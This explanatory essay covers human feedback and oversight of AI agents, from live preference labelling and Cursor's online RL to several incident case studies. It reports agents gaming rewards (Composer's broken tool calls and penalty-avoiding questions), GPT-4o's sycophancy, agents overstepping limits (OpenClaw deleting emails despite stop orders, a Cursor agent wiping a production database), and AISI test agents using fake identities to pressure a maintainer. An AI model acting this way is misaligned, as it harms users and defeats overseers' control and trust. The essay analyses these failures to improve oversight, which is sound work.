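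Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. They excluded the hands-off group, who never intervened. The best model was right on 85.3% of test steps, but a rule that always predicted no intervention was equally accurate, because people let most steps pass. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4 percentage points is relative to untrained versions of the models, which did much worse than this rule.

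A fairer measure is the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of interventions that the model predicted with the share of its predictions that were right. The best trained model scored 0.30, compared with 0.29 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training and 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step. The test contained only about 37 interventions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

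The researchers then built an agent that asked for help only when a model expected the user to step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the first participants had rated the original agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the original, and the study did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The ratings suggest people like being asked at better moments, but don't measure how many mistakes the agent avoided.

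Predicting when people step in is also a questionable goal, because people often fail to step in when they should. A model trained on an office manager who never checks addresses would learn not to ask her about them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, instead used SWE-chat and other records with known outcomes to train small models to judge whether stepping in would help the agent complete its task. GPT-5.5 proposed the training labels, and human checkers rejected a quarter of the proposed interventions. The trained models raised completion by up to 14% on one set of programming tasks and up to 10% on another.

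### Labels from people doing the job

Some companies collect preference labels while people work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb in which the "agents" are human support staff. When a customer writes, a language model drafts two replies. The staff member marks which is better and by how much, says whether they will use it and why, rates the documents it draws on, and adds any document the model missed.

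Refusing a bad draft is a live intervention that later becomes training data.

At Airbnb, forty staff members labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 each per day, while remaining as productive as colleagues who did no labelling. They worked on a messaging service where customers expected a reply within hours rather than seconds. The new system cut the time needed to update the models from three months, under the previous labelling process, to weeks.

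| | Before retraining | After training on offline labels | After training on labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match between the model's sources and those people chose | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The share of drafts that staff used also rose by 4.5%. Offline labels alone produced roughly half of each gain in the table, so much of the improvement came from retraining on Airbnb's own cases, whether the labels were live or offline. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of live labels, because the test cases came from the same live system.

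Airbnb then tested whether the timing mattered. On about 2,000 cases, staff gave their labels either while serving the customer or after the conversation ended. Labelling immediately made almost no difference to preference labels and helped only with naming missing documents, where agreement with reviewers rose from 64% to 77%. The staff's knowledge of the case therefore seems to matter more than when they compare the replies. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving those comparisons until after the customer has an answer.

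### Retraining within hours

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has shortened the cycle much further. Its Tab feature suggests the next change to a program, which the user can accept with one key or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

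$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer.

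In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from people using the current model, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

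This training produced modest gains in a comparison of versions on real users. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor still relied on artificial training tasks for the later Composer 2.5, so live use has not replaced other kinds of training.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply before Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A model's question can therefore reflect caution or penalty avoidance, and it may be impossible to tell which from the log alone.

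Fast retraining removes several of the usual differences between offline and online feedback. Users do the labelling, they judge outputs from the current model, and the wait for a retrained model drops from months to hours. The remaining difference is that only online feedback can change the output it concerns. If the office manager refuses the email to Bergman at 9 a.m., a model trained on her refusal could be in use by the afternoon, but only the refusal itself protects the salary file.

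Speed also makes the quality of each signal more important. An edit that stays in the code counts in the model's favour even if the user never looked at it. With a five-hour cycle, a developer has little time to find misleading signals before they affect the next model. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent, because users now respond within an hour of an edit, but an agent working alone in the background might not hear from anyone for several hours.

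### Whether long use erodes the skill to oversee

All these systems depend on people who can tell good work from bad. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually weakens this ability. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that operators get less practice at a task once it is automated but are still needed when something goes wrong.

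An office manager who has sent payroll emails for years knows that Anna Bergman works for a supplier, though she could lose her skill at checking these emails. Her successor, who has only ever approved the assistant's emails, might never acquire that skill. The successor may never learn where Bergman works, and so can't notice the mistake.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that the damage could spread through training. Tired users may approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If the developer treats those approvals as success, the next model will produce more such summaries, making careful checking even less likely. A company that retrains every few hours could repeat this cycle many times before anyone noticed.

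One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The three researchers reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better-trained models will make supervision unnecessary. They answer that training on preferences can't fix the problem if the people giving those preferences have stopped checking.

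The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers draw on earlier forms of automation, users' own accounts, and studies of tasks such as writing essays with AI, but they did not test the same supervisors over months. The usage records are also inconclusive. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, so they don't appear to have given up supervising, but the interruption rate doesn't measure the mistakes they missed. Approval of permission prompts rose from 93% to 97% within months, but the agent may have improved, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

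Companies could test the argument with records that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose. Most of these have an innocent explanation as well:

| Record | What would suggest declining oversight | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each review | It falls, even for complex actions | Users have learned where to look |
| Share of actions refused | It falls over time | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
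| Requests for more information | They don't increase when the stakes do | The prompt already explains enough |
| Audits of past approvals | They find more mistakes that users approved | The agent is doing harder work |
| Harmless errors planted on purpose | Users catch fewer of them | Users are tired or less motivated |

Planted errors are the most useful because the company knows the right answer and can keep the difficulty constant. To separate lost skill from tiredness, it could test people after a break and have them do the task without AI. Poor results after a break would suggest lost skill, since tiredness should pass with rest.

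In the strongest test, a company would randomly assign some staff to do part of their work without AI every week and compare them with colleagues who only supervise. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, it would need to plant about 400 errors at the start and another 400 some months later, which is ten per person each time for a group of 40. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so a few months would give the effect plenty of time to appear.

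Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that such records are also a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff performance. People who know the company is timing their reviews may leave each prompt open for longer without reading it.

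## Incidents in which feedback failed or worked

Mistakes that people missed seldom appear in usage records, but they come to light after an incident because the damage leads someone to work out what happened, who could have acted and when.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are also offline feedback, although the user rates one answer instead of comparing two.

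The new model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the release | Formal tests and a trial with a small group of users look good, but some expert testers feel that something is slightly off |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
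| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night it changes the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On May 2, it added that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, as labellers' choices did in the experiments on flattery.

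OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall, but if it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. With the 40% weight, a starting model that gave each answer half the time would give the flattering answer 88% of the time after training with β = 0.1.

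OpenAI could have stopped the update before it reached the public. A launch decision works like an approval gate, so the reviewers had no deadline. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to users who had liked the model than to testers who had doubts. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that summary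 is right, management overruled reviewers who had found the fault.

Once OpenAI decided to act, it could reword the system prompt or restore the old version of the model, neither of which required training. Rewording the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, reduced much of the problem about three days after the release began. Restoring the old version took longer, but its weights already existed and it had already been in use. To retrain the model, OpenAI would first have had to find out which of the combined changes was to blame, and it was still investigating on May 2.

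Developers can roll back an update without first finding the cause of the problem, but this also removes any improvements in the update, and the old version may have faults too. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

Five days is faster than a labelling project but slower than a conversation. A user may act on the model's advice within minutes, for example by sending a furious message to a relative. The timing condition, that people must notice, act and halt the system before the harm occurs, therefore failed for anyone who followed such advice that weekend. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

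Asking those users to approve each answer would not have helped much, because many of them liked the flattery. Better offline feedback could help more. OpenAI decided to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used the open-source agent OpenClaw for weeks to sort a small test inbox. In February 2026, she gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway (Fortune, 2026).

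The agent ran on a Mac mini, and Yue was following it from her phone through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduces her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going. One of its commands carried the comment "Nuclear option" and was written to trash everything from before February 15 that was not on its keep list. Yue ran to the computer and killed all the processes on it. By then, the agent had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

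Yue traced the failure to the size of her inbox. When a session contains more text than the model can handle, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait. Yue called this a rookie mistake and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. That inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so the problem would not have appeared there.

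She was not sure that compaction was the whole explanation. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She also asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it answered that it did and had violated it. This is weak evidence of the cause, since her question had just repeated the instruction.

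The request to confirm before acting was only a sentence in the conversation, although it sounded like an approval gate. An approval gate is part of the harness, which holds each deletion for approval regardless of what the model has read or lost. Yan cites the case to illustrate the difference between an instruction in ordinary language and an enforced limit.

The timing condition failed because the agent took too long to halt. Yue noticed the problem and told the agent to stop within about a minute, but her messages did not stop it, and it deleted more emails while she ran to the computer. Some of the damage was probably reversible, since the agent was using Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. Another OpenClaw user had no such remedy when his agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages from his iMessage account, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Daily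 Star.

OpenClaw quickly made its agent easier to stop. A test version dated February 24 added phrases that end a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). Its notes do not mention Yue, but the phrases match hers. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now also lists "stop don't do anything", so all three of her orders would work today.

However, the phrase has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list of approved phrases, so by default the running agent would receive it as guidance at the model's next step and might not follow it. Users can choose a setting that makes any new message end the current run. A person in a panic is unlikely to remember the approved phrases, so a stop button would be safer.

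Preference labels could not have saved Yue's emails, but they could make such failures rarer by training models to keep restrictions when they summarise a session and to stop when told to. Even a well-trained model cannot follow an instruction that the summary has left out. Requiring human approval for deletions would have protected the inbox despite the faulty summary.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

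On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The Cursor agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which programmers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume, roughly the equivalent of a disk, at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, a key that lets software use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the same volume.

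Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway eventually recovered the database, but Saturday's disruption had already happened. In the company's explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the token had access to everything in the account and that Railway's process had not made it obvious how to choose a narrower one. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion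 without any human feedback.

Someone watching the agent would have had about nine seconds to notice the command, understand it and stop it. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so even an alert person might not have known that the volume held live data. An approval gate in Cursor would have removed the time limit, but the person would still have had to work out what the volume held. Crane proposes that Railway should require a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as having a person type the volume's name. The person could also see from a name like "production database" what was about to be deleted.

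Railway instead lengthened the time between a deletion request and the resulting harm. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which users could undo them. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions by software. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him more than enough time to undo the deletion.

The gap in Railway's protection was known. Another customer lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. In a Railway help thread about that loss, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained that deletion by software was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's later explanation as an admission of some responsibility.

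Training the agent after the deletion could not have helped PocketOS. Even Cursor's five-hour training cycle for its own model takes 2,000 times as long as the deletion did. Earlier training might have made the agent more likely to ask about the login problem, and it would have benefited other companies too. But the agent broke its written rules against destructive actions, so Crane argues that such rules can't be the only protection. An undo period works even when the model ignores its instructions.

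### Three actions that an automated reviewer blocked

Anthropic describes three actions that its automated reviewer blocked inside the company:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs on a shared computer cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
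- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account.

The reviewer stopped all three actions before they ran. In the first case, it refused the upload and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic says that each time, the agent either found a safer way or checked with the user before continuing.

The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it used a token meant for another purpose and deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete. A reviewer that compares each action with the user's request would have had good reason to block that command, but might still have missed it. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment.

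A person at an approval gate might have recognised that an internal report did not belong on the public website. The cloud role would have been harder to judge, because its name may mean little to someone who does not manage cloud accounts. Preference training could make all three attempts less common, but these models had already been trained extensively and still made them.

Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do this must switch out of automated review or run the command themselves. For certain code transfers, the reviewer also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

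Anthropic, which makes the reviewer, reported these cases in an article promoting it. They show that the reviewer can block serious mistakes in real work, but Anthropic did not publish a matching list of harmful actions it allowed.

### A maintainer who refused harmful code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

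AISI's *Incident Report* dates the agents' unauthorised actions to July 25–28. AISI learned of them on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began checking within minutes and, within an hour of the alert, had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

The maintainer could take as long as necessary to intervene, because a proposed change to an open-source project has no effect until a maintainer accepts it. AISI's staff had to detect the problem while the agents were still running, but their monitoring worked only after the fact. By the time they stopped the runs, agents had been taking unauthorised actions for up to three days and had tried to contact real people. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance.

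One maintainer's refusal does not show how often reviewers catch bad changes. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to fix most of the silent defects in an agent's code. A maintainer who receives changes from strangers has more reason to be suspicious than those programmers had, and this one may also have been unusually careful.

AISI responded by building monitoring that can flag or block actions while a test is running, and it is also restricting internet access during such tests. Before the incident, it had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to stay within the task. Offline feedback had therefore not been enough, although the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible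 to solve within the agent's limits.

AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs and cannot yet say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also not certain when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world.

### What reported cases leave out

Newspapers are more likely to report a deleted database than a refused command. Suppose reviewers block 900 of 1,000 harmful actions. If newspapers report ten of the 100 failures and one of the 900 successes, readers will see ten failures for every success, even though review worked 90% of the time. Coverage also favours incidents involving well-known people. Yue's emails attracted attention largely because she works on AI safety.

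Successful preference labelling is even harder to see. If the office assistant has been trained to ask which Anna the manager means, the salary file stays inside the company and there is no incident to report. Failures of preference labelling can also go unnoticed. Users noticed the GPT-4o update because it changed the model's manner for so many people at once. A fault in one answer out of 10,000 could affect many more people over a year without anyone connecting the cases.

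Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal by the automated reviewer. The published figure does not show how many of those refusals prevented harm and how many blocked harmless commands.

A company could check the reviewer's decisions by drawing random samples of blocked and allowed actions and asking independent engineers what each blocked action would have done and what each allowed action did. The blocked sample would show how much harm the reviewer prevents and how much useful work it obstructs. The allowed sample would reveal mistakes that caused no visible damage, including some that a person had approved.
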